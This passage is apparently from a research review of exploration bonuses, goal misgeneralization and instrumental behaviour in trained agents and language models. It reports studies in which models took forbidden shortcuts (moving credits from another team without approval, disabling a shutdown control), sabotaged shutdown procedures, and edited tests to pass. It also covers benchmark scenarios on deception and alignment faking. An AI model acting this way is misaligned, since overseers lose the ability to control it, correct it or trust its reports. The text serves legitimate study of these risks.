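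| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The random-network bonus made a very large difference in the first three games and little or none in the others. In *Pitfall!*, the agent earned no points with either the bonus or task reward alone. So even among games chosen for their rare rewards, novelty-seeking helped in only about half.

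*Montezuma's Revenge* also provides a small test of whether a novelty bonus leads an agent to keep its options open. The first level has four keys and six doors, and each key can open any one door. The agent must open the last two doors to finish the level, so it has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening an easy door earns points immediately. The bonus made the agent explore rooms, but Burda and colleagues found that the novelty reward for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, and that the agent rarely found the right strategy.

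Once the agent had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often started interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull, slipping between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach, so the agent rarely experienced them. The agent was still earning the bonus, so its behaviour does not show whether it would have valued novelty without the bonus.

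### The television problem

An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck on anything random. To demonstrate this, Burda and colleagues put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent's model could never learn to predict the next channel, so the agent kept receiving the bonus for changing it. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal with enough training.

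The agent with the surprise bonus fell into a similar trap in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The experimenters had the game repeat the agent's previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves. Near the edge of a room, the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next, so it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. As a result, it scored 400, about a sixth as much as an agent with no bonus.

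The random-network bonus was supposed to avoid this problem because its target is a fixed function of the screen. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested agents that carried the television with them and could watch it at any time, and the television still attracted the agent with this bonus. A random picture can be a new screen, even if its target is fixed. The television had no effect on an agent trained on task reward alone. Only one bonus in the comparison did better than task reward alone, by 0.9 to 0.85, and it was designed to distinguish new kinds of surprise from familiar ones.

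Counting visits is another way to avoid noisy televisions, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that it works reliably in small grid worlds. In larger environments, an agent may never see exactly the same thing twice, so designers have to estimate how similar each observation is to earlier ones.

An empowerment bonus can also keep an agent in one place, like the mouse that stays among the levers. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) proposes testing such agents in environments with limited resources, where they could not stay in one place indefinitely.

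### Comparisons with a stronger learner

New bonuses often come with new learning algorithms, longer training and more tuning, any of which could raise scores. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, therefore gave several bonuses to the same learner, Rainbow, and trained every agent on 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and then tested it on other games.

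Their main comparison was with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. They reduced ε from 1 to 0.01 early in training. This method gives the agent no reward for novelty. Aubret and colleagues note that such simple methods work well when rewards are frequent.

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the ε-greedy agent did poorly, while agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points and often scored higher. An agent with a bonus based on estimated visit counts reached 5,000. But on five of the six hard games, the bonuses did about as well as ε-greedy exploration, and on *Gravitar* ε-greedy did significantly better than some of them. A bonus's performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* did not predict its performance on other games.

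On easier games, the visit-count bonus made the agent worse in all but one case. The surprise and random-network bonuses only matched ε-greedy exploration. The most consistent method overall was to add random noise to the agent's network and train it on task reward alone, which varies the agent's behaviour without giving it a new goal.

These results may differ from the six-game table for several reasons. Ali Taïga and colleagues trained for about a tenth as long, and they used the random-network bonus without the techniques that had accompanied it, some of which had been critical to its score. But they also point out that researchers had labelled these games hard because an older learner had failed at them with ε-greedy exploration. Rainbow is better at identifying which earlier actions led to a reward, and ε-greedy often did as well as the bonuses when paired with it. This fits the finding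 by Sorg and colleagues that a drive stops helping once an agent can plan far enough ahead.

A stronger learner can also make better use of a bonus. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Burda and colleagues increased the number of game copies a purely curious agent learned from in parallel from 128 to 2,048. The agent then explored much more of the game, discovering 11 levels and defeating bosses. More copies also raised scores with the random-network bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*. So the gap between training with a bonus and training on task reward alone tends to close when a more capable learner can find and use the task reward without help, but it may remain while that reward is too rare to find.

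### Tool use without a curiosity bonus

An environment can also give agents reasons to explore without an exploration bonus. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. Both teams also lost points for straying too far from the play area. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to prepare. The agents earned no points for touching a box or trying anything new.

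The agents first learned to run and chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders began moving boxes together and locking them in place to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Within about 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building.

Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto it, and ride it to the shelter. The simulation allowed this because an agent could push itself along even while standing on the box it was gripping. The hiders responded by locking every box before building anything.

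In this last stage, the hiders took control of nearly everything useful in their world. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it, so each box the hiders locked was one fewer tool for the seekers. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, so we need not assume they valued boxes or control for their own sake. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense as a means to their goals, and the hiders are a trained example of this behavior.

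Baker and colleagues also trained agents in this environment with intrinsic rewards. They concluded that competition may work better in more complex environments and leads to behaviour closer to the skills people care about. They then gave both kinds of agents new tests of memory for hidden objects, navigation and construction. On several tests, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster or reached higher scores than agents trained with intrinsic rewards or agents with no earlier training. The differences were "not drastic", and much of what the agents had learned was hard to reuse.

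This experiment compared competition with curiosity, so it leaves open whether hiders with a curiosity bonus would have beaten hiders without one. The task reward was also unusually informative, since agents scored at every step after the preparation phase, and their opponents kept creating new problems at about the right level of difficulty. A nine-room maze with one point at the far end offers nothing comparable, and a beginner there gets no feedback. Scale also mattered, since training never reached the fourth stage with the smaller amounts of experience per update that Baker and colleagues tried.

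### Learning to explore from repeated tasks

An agent that faces many related tasks can learn that exploring increases its total reward. Suppose a mouse has one lever that always gives half a pellet. A second lever has a 0.4 probability of being one that gives a whole pellet every time; otherwise it never gives any. The mouse loses 0.1 pellets on average by trying the second lever, because it gives up 0.5 for an expected 0.4. But if that lever turns out to be better, the mouse gets an extra half pellet in every later round, which makes the expected gain 0.2 per round. With even one later round, the expected gain exceeds the loss.

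The mouse has no reason to try the second lever if the experimenter changes the levers every round, because what it learns will be out of date. It also has no reason to try the lever if it will forget the result. If its training gives it credit only for the immediate pellet, it will learn not to try the second lever.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested which of these three conditions are necessary. They call the conditions recurring structure, memory and long-horizon credit assignment. Earlier papers, including the one that introduced RL², had shown that agents with memory can learn to explore from task reward alone. Rentschler and Roberts trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action from a record of past actions, observations and rewards. In one set of tasks, the model chose among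 three levers with different chances of paying out. In the other, it had to cross a grid with holes and earned more for reaching the goal sooner.

In the standard version, each task lasted 30 episodes on average, and the agent could look back over 1,024 tokens, the units in which the model reads its record. The scores below are scaled so that random actions average 0 and an agent that already knows the answer scores 1.

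| Version | Three levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 episodes per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 episodes per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 episode per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 64 tokens of memory | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens of memory | −0.052 | – |

With three levers, the standard agent, which had no exploration bonus, did better than both ε-greedy exploration (0.499) and Thompson sampling (0.614). In Thompson sampling, an agent draws a random guess of each lever's value based on the evidence so far, then pulls the lever with the highest guess.

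Removing repetition or memory eliminated the advantage, as the mouse example suggests. But these scores measure success directly and exploration only indirectly. If the levers change after every pull, no agent can beat chance, however much it explores. An agent with very little memory might try every lever and still score nothing because it forgets which one was best. Rentschler and Roberts therefore also recorded where agents went in one of the grids. Over successive episodes, the agents reached squares farther from the start and fell into holes less often. Some never found the goal. Others found it early by chance and then stopped exploring, as one would expect of agents without a separate drive for novelty.

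In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts removed all credit for rewards in later episodes. The score in the grid fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but surprisingly, the score with three levers hardly changed. This agent had no training incentive to give up a pellet now for information that would help later, yet it still varied its choices at first and became more consistent as evidence accumulated. Rentschler and Roberts think the model's estimates vary seemingly at random with the details of its record, which produces something close to Thompson sampling, but they have not established this theoretically. If they are right, some exploration comes from noise in the agent's judgement rather than being a goal or a means to one.

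All the study's training data came from random actions, which limits the comparison with bonuses because the agent did not have to find rewards in training through its own exploration. Random actions can find rewards with three levers or in a small grid, but they almost never get far in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rentschler and Roberts also did not train an agent with a bonus on the same tasks. Their results show that a capable learner can acquire a habit of exploring from task reward alone, once its training includes enough examples of exploration leading to reward.

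### Bonuses in the training of language models

Since 2025, much of this research has moved to language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a fixed rule checks whether the answer is correct. The reward depends only on the answer, so it is purely a task reward. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) cites work by the AI developer DeepSeek as evidence that large-scale training with such rewards leads models to reason at greater length and solve harder problems.

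A common training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them. Each answer's advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and correct answers earn 1 point, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The correct answers then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. But if all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, much like the agent that never reaches the ninth room.

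As training makes successful answers more likely, a model may also stop trying alternatives too soon, a problem that researchers call entropy collapse. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that when models are rewarded only for accuracy, improvement often slows and performance can even decline, especially on complex problems.

To counter this, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, rewarded a model for answers that it found improbable itself. The bonus for an answer of T tokens is

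B = −(1/T) Σ log π(o_t | earlier tokens, question)

where π is the probability the model gave to each token o_t it wrote. A routine answer has a low B and an unusual one a high B. To stop the model from writing improbable nonsense, Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the reward for the answer itself. If the cap is a quarter and answers earn 1 or −1, an unusual correct answer can earn up to 1.25, and an unusual wrong answer still loses at least 0.75. The bonus thus favours unfamiliar solutions that work and punishes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

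Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised its average accuracy from 9.2% to 48.2%, and adding the exploration bonus raised it to 50.6%. The bonus helped more when the model had 16 attempts at each problem. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, it raised the share solved at least once from 41.9% to 48.5%.

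How long the bonus lasted mattered as much as whether there was one. With a constant weight throughout training, the model averaged 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the schedule. Keeping the bonus strong early and then dropping it abruptly worked best. Dai and colleagues compared the schedules on the same four sets of problems they used for the main result, so the gain of 2.4 points may partly reflect picking the best of several attempts.

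The model with the bonus did about 5% better in relative terms, an advantage that many rounds of selection could amplify. But here selection would favour a temporary bonus. A developer who kept whichever training method scored highest would end up with a model that had been rewarded only for correct answers in the last part of its training. The learned reward that encouraged agents to search for an invisible goal and then go straight back to it had a similar pattern.

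Dai and colleagues also tried a bonus for uncertainty. The model's critic predicts how much reward an answer will get. They gave it several separate outputs and rewarded the model for steps on which those outputs differed. Under PPO, a different training method, average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 outputs but only to 46.6% with two. When they based the bonus on visit counts instead, almost all the model's answers fell into the same few categories, so the counts did not distinguish new lines of reasoning from old ones.

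All these results come from one fairly small model, so they do not show whether the gain shrinks as models grow. Larger models might benefit less from a bonus because they already solve more of the problems at least some of the time. But if developers give them harder problems, correct answers could be just as rare as before, and a bonus just as useful.

Other methods change how the model explores without separately rewarding novelty. *Reasoning with Exploration* adds a limited uncertainty term to the advantage of each step, which strengthens learning where the model was unsure without changing the direction of learning. It reports substantial improvements even when the model has many attempts at each problem. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) identifies the points in a solution where the model was most uncertain and has it continue from there in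 several ways. The outcomes of these continuations provide feedback on the intermediate steps, and the paper reports more stable training and a greater number of fully correct solutions. In this method, the training procedure determines where the model explores, and the model's reward can remain tied to solving the problem.

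## Experiments on the goals that trained agents acquire

For goals and capability to correlate, a trained agent has to come to value for its own sake a behaviour that was useful in training. Training scores show how well agents explore, but not whether this has happened. Researchers have tested for it mainly by training an agent where some object is useful and then testing it where the object is useless.

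In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents in mazes containing keys and chests. The agents earned a reward for each chest they opened, but none for collecting keys. Opening a chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. An agent that wants keys only to open chests should lose interest in them once it has enough to open every chest.

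### How a means could become an end

These agents had two parts, an actor that chose each action and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. After each step, the simplest method of this kind calculates the action's advantage:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward at that step, γ is the discount factor, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely in similar situations. If picking up a key gives no reward but raises the critic's estimate from 0.4 to 0.8, and γ is 0.99, the advantage is 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 0.392. Training then strengthens the tendency to pick up keys about as much as if each key had earned a reward of 0.39. The key was valuable only because it led to a chest, but the update contains no information about that.

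Alexander Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever in an agent's network led to the reward, and that the trained agent need not want reward at all. He calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to eat pizza would qualify if it reliably chose a reward signal without pizza over pizza without a reward signal.

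Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. The writer Gwern objects that reward *is* the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. A forum post about the exchange, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, asks for proofs or experiments that would establish how broad that range is. Reward is clearly the target for some agents, such as Singh and colleagues' foraging bird, which used its reward to plan.

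The dispute matters for built-in drives because an agent whose goal is reward would collect keys only as a means to reward. If Turner is right about the agents he describes, their values depend on which tendencies training strengthened, and they could plausibly value keys for their own sake.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe how a network could come to have a goal in a stronger sense than having a bundle of tendencies. They call a system an "optimizer" only if it searches through possible plans or actions for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not search for ways to do so. They call a trained network that does search a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective a mesa-objective. A mesa-objective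 would be a clear case of a final goal, whereas a goal that an observer attributes to an agent just to explain its behaviour may have no such search behind it.

They summarise the relation between training and the internal objective in two lines:

θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training selects the network parameters θ whose policy π_θ does best on the training objective, O_base. The network in turn selects the policy that does best on its own objective, O_mesa. The first selection depends only on the policy's behaviour, so training can keep any internal objective that leads to good behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, where only the lamp earns reward. A network whose objective is light and one whose objective is button presses will both press as often as they can. The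 delay in the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but both networks earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either.

Hubinger and colleagues also give reasons why training might favour a proxy, such as keys, over the real objective, such as chests. A network whose only goal is to reach chests has to work out in every new maze that keys lead to chests. A network that has keys as a goal can skip this step and use the computation to find them. Hubinger and colleagues call this pre-computation, and suggest that people care about food and pain for a similar reason. Training also improves a network in small steps, each of which has to improve performance given what the network can already do. To pursue keys, a network needs a model of how actions lead to keys. It needs a further model of how keys lead to chests before it can pursue keys for the sake of chests, so the goal of getting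 keys may develop first.

Pre-computation saves more work in complicated environments, but only if the proxy keeps leading to the real objective. Things that are useful in many situations therefore make better proxies. Suppose a mouse learns 20 tasks, each with a different food as its reward, and keys help in 18 of them. Training strengthens its liking for keys in 18 tasks, but its liking for a particular food, such as cheese, in only one. If the mouse can't tell which food is the reward in its current task, a general liking for keys may be the most reliable goal it can acquire.

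Now suppose each task begins with a picture of the food that earns the reward. Training can then strengthen one goal, getting whatever is in the picture, in all 20 tasks. A mouse with that goal can use keys in 18 tasks and ignore them in the other two. Similarly, a language model that reads its goal from each instruction has less need for a fixed goal of its own. It still has to work out how to reach the goal each time, and a habit of grabbing keys would save some of that work. Instructions therefore weaken the case for learned drives more than the case for learned habits.

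A means can also become an end before the agent starts learning, if the designer's reward treats it as one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that learns what Alice wants by watching her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may want to be healthy. According to the paper, common methods of learning rewards from people's choices don't distinguish these possibilities, and in some environments confusing them leads to very bad outcomes. An assistant that learned people's taste for money or influence in this way could have an option-seeking goal because its reward specified one. This would show how designers can install such a goal, but not that capability tends to produce it.

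### Agents that keep collecting what they no longer need

Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. The agent can open at most three chests, one per key, so collecting every key and visiting chests along the way earns nearly all the available reward. A test maze has six keys and three chests, so the agent can use only three of the keys. If each extra key takes ten steps to fetch and the discount factor γ is 0.99, fetching all three extras before opening a chest reduces that chest's value to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, of what it was.

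The agents trained by Langosco and colleagues routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. They failed the test in the sense that they kept pursuing a means after it had stopped helping. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests, and suggest that agents may learn this goal because keys give more frequent feedback than chests. They call the general pattern goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on.

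It is much less clear whether these agents value keys. The top right corner of the screen showed the keys an agent already held, and some agents spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Because they already owned those keys, a learned habit of heading for anything that looks like a key seems a better explanation than a desire to own keys. Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

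Persistence is also weaker evidence of a goal in these agents than in a live mouse, because the experimenters stopped training before the test and the networks could no longer change their policies, however badly collecting keys worked out. A mouse that gives up food week after week has had time to learn not to. To separate a goal from a habit in a fixed network, an experimenter could put a surplus key where the agent could reach it only by an unfamiliar method, such as pushing a box that never mattered in training. An agent acting from a habit tied to familiar sights should fail to get the key, while one that wanted the key and could plan might find the new method. The experimenter could then measure how much the agent wanted surplus keys by deducting some of its reward for each one and letting it see the size of the deduction beforehand.

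*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder case. An agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned nothing, but a collision between a monster and a shielded agent destroyed both the monster and the shield. The researchers trained some agents in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested them in 200-step episodes. There the agents often destroyed every monster but kept collecting shields, and they gathered fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes.

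The behaviour of agents trained in short episodes fell between the intended behaviour and a simple preference for shields over apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had seen mazes without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained in 200-step episodes. These agents had used shields to survive but had learned to stop seeking them once the monsters were gone, and then picked them up about as often as an agent moving at random.

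Shah and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires to pursue it. The shield experiment therefore shows that the agent learned an objective, but its behaviour could reflect either a habit or a final goal.

In another of their experiments, the agent kept learning throughout and earned reward for chopping down trees. Trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent first became good enough at chopping to destroy nearly all of them, then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. Leaving trees standing makes future harvests possible, and the agent learned to do it from the reward for chopping.

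### Which proxies agents learn

Agents also mistake things other than generally useful objects for their goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the video game *CoinRun*, where the only reward is for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the agents usually ran past it to the end. Agents trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was moved, and ignored the cheese. Agents trained to find a yellow line were tested with a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

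Moving right, reaching the top corner and seeking the colour yellow do not help with most tasks. They happened to coincide with reward in one set of levels. Most of these results therefore show that learned objectives can differ from the reward, but not whether those objectives tend towards gaining control or keeping options open. The results on keys and shields come closer to showing such a tendency, since agents used these objects, though even a key is useful only where there are locks.

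A further test on *CoinRun* makes it harder to say what goal such an agent has. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood at the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. It should have stopped at the wall if its goal had been the place its critic rated highest. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to rate the wall highly, so the two parts of the agent implied different goals.

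Langosco and colleagues reduced the error by varying the training levels, though the amount of variety needed depended on the proxy. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. In the maze, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region where cheese could appear was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a result that explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Scale the possible reward in each level to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that pursuing the proxy is also the best way to pursue the true goal except in a fraction α of training levels. An agent that pursues only the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so its average loss is

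(1 − α) × 0 + α × (at most 1) ≤ α

If training stops once an agent is within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can pass. For example, suppose surplus keys appear in 1% of training mazes and training accepts any score within 2% of the best. An agent whose goal is to collect keys will then pass. If 90% of the mazes it faces after training have surplus keys, and it loses more than half the reward in each of those mazes by collecting them, it will lose more than 45% of the possible reward overall.

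The theorem shows that such an agent could survive training, but not how often training produces one, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran experiments. Training on randomly chosen levels produced agents with the wrong goal. Fewer agents acquired the wrong goal, though some still did, when a second program searched for training levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score.

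This is a problem for the idea that capable agents have more drives. Better training means a smaller ε. Once ε is well below the average loss that a drive causes in training, an agent with that drive no longer qualifies, so the agents with the best scores should be the ones that collect keys only when keys help. The exception is a drive that causes no loss in training, because then α is zero and more training on the same levels would not remove it. Keeping options open might be such a drive in many training environments, since spare options often do no harm in a short task. An experimenter could check by adding levels where unused options take up time or reduce reward.

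### Useless keys and useless shortcuts for language models

Language models can repeat a useful action where it is not needed, even with no change to their weights. Shah and colleagues instructed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as j + o − 6 once it knew all the values. They also showed it ten sample dialogues, each about an expression with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for both values before answering. When a new expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and then answered 8.

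Asking for information is useful in many tasks, but here the model asked even when there was nothing to learn. Ten examples of asking first are enough to explain this, since the model could have been continuing their pattern. If it had a final goal of gaining information, it should also ask without those examples. Adding a few dialogues with no unknowns would test this, because the asking should stop if the model was copying a pattern but continue if it had a separate goal of gaining information.

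Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, on tasks with keys and doors. The model saw a text map and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

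In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and in 75.5% on a matching map without one. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's routes on the two maps and found an average overlap of 65.6%, which they take as evidence that the key changed its path. Some of that difference could be chance, because the model chose its moves partly at random and two runs on the same map would also differ. Repeated runs without the key would show how often the model takes the path where the key had been.

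Even if the key attracted the model, the model may not have valued keys for their own sake. The instructions explained what keys and doors were, so the model may have fetched the key in the mistaken belief that it might be needed. To test this, the experimenters could state that the map has no doors and that the key does nothing, and then make the path with the key one step longer.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in more realistic work. It tested ten language models on seven jobs in a simulated computer system. In one, the model had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. The official method was to scale the service down and ask for an extension, and a shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts involved disabling a shutdown control, overriding a maintenance notice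 or using an account with more privileges.

Each model did all eight versions of each job three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The rules permitted the shortcut in two of the versions, but it helped with the job in only one of them. Between those two versions, the rate fell by 7.6 percentage points when the shortcut no longer helped. Calculated from the reported differences, the models took it in 17 of 210 runs when it was useful and one of 210 when it was not.

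A model that valued credits or its own continued operation for their own sake should sometimes have taken them when they were free and allowed, even if they did not help with the job. These models almost never did, which fits treating them as a means to finishing the job much better than having a drive for them. Blocking the official method had an even larger effect. With the shortcut forbidden, models used it in 4 of 210 runs when the official method worked and in 37 of 210 when it did not. Describing the job as critically important made no difference.

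Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also reviewed the records of the 86 cases and confirmed that in 83 of them the model took a shortcut to complete the task. In 74 of these the model had tried the official method first, and in 78 it gave the needs of the job as its reason for the shortcut. When scaling down left the cloud service 500 credits short, the model GLM-5.1 transferred the missing credits from another team. GPT-5.5, facing the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

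The test could miss a weak drive, because each job was short and a useless shortcut still took some effort. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, so the contrast may depend on very few models. A model might also behave well because it recognises a test, although the researchers found clear statements of this in only 11 runs. It would help to use longer jobs, make spare resources free to take, and state clearly that they won't be needed for later jobs, since otherwise it could be sensible for a model to save credits for later.

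Unclear instructions can also produce behavior that looks like a drive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier tests in which language models often sabotaged a shutdown procedure while solving simple math problems. In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda attributed much of this to ambiguity about whether the models should finish the problems or allow the shutdown. A model that avoids shutdown because it thinks its instructions require it to finish the problems is avoiding shutdown as a means of completing the task.

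### Instrumental behaviour at different stages of training

If reinforcement learning turns useful behaviour into goals, models should show more of that behaviour after reinforcement learning than before. Yufei He and colleagues designed the benchmark InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 written scenarios cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, deceiving people and pretending to be aligned. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow one open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training.

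The model had first learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Direct preference optimisation then trained it to favour the better of two answers. Finally, it went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. At each stage, another language model, GPT-4o, rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 1. The rates below are the share of answers that scored at least 0.5.

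| Point in training | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Released model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Much of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and by the end the rate was less than half its starting value. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% on release. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct mathematics or code gives a model little incentive to gather resources or resist shutdown, and may narrow what it tends to write.

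The size of the fall is uncertain, partly because the researchers cut off every answer after 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning of this kind often makes models reason for longer, so later versions may have run out of tokens before proposing anything objectionable. Repeating the test with a much higher limit would show whether they did. The measured rate also depends on the choice of judge. The judgments of a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched GPT-4o's on 88% of the released model's answers but on only 55% at step 200, where the measured rate was highest.

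Alparslan and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the scenarios explained the pattern. They removed the part of the scores that predicted whether a scenario used harmful language, and the averages stayed the same to three decimal places at all 16 points in training. This agreement is suspiciously exact, because if the method adjusted only differences from the average, it would have left the averages unchanged whether or not the wording explained the pattern.

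The model's answers are weak evidence about its final goals. In some scenarios, deception would help with the assigned task. In one, the model reports on a project to a boss who may replace the model if the project looks likely to fail. If the model hides a delay, it could be doing so to achieve the assigned goal, or it could be playing a character because the text resembles stories about such characters. In another scenario, the prompt explicitly invites the model to describe steps that people may not notice, so the model could simply be following instructions.

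A better comparison would train two copies of the model taken after preference optimisation. One would practise with rewards for correct solutions, and the other would imitate correct solutions to the same problems for the same length of time. If only the first began to favour resources or survival, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. The experimenters would then repeat each scenario with the benefit of resources or survival removed, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did, and with the model in several roles. A preference that belongs to a persona should change with the role, while one that the model holds only as a means to another goal should disappear when the benefit is removed.

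### Learning to exploit the reward

Reward hacking is getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. For example, a coding model might alter the tests so that a broken program passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that this has become a systemic risk because large models can reason about how their work is evaluated. The survey treats goal misgeneralization as closely related, but Langosco and colleagues separate the two because an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on a correct measure, whereas reward hacking exploits a flawed measure to score well.

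A model that alters its tests may not be a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, even though it takes the reward and leaves the task undone. It may only have learned that editing test files works, just as the maze agents learned to collect keys. A trained agent does not always use the rewards it can observe. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept losing points, although it could observe its past rewards.

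To test whether the coding model wants reward or just has a habit of editing tests, an experimenter could give it a new kind of check that it cannot cheat by editing files, along with some unfamiliar way to raise its score. A model that wants reward should look for the new exploit, while one with the habit should keep editing files even though this doesn't raise its score.

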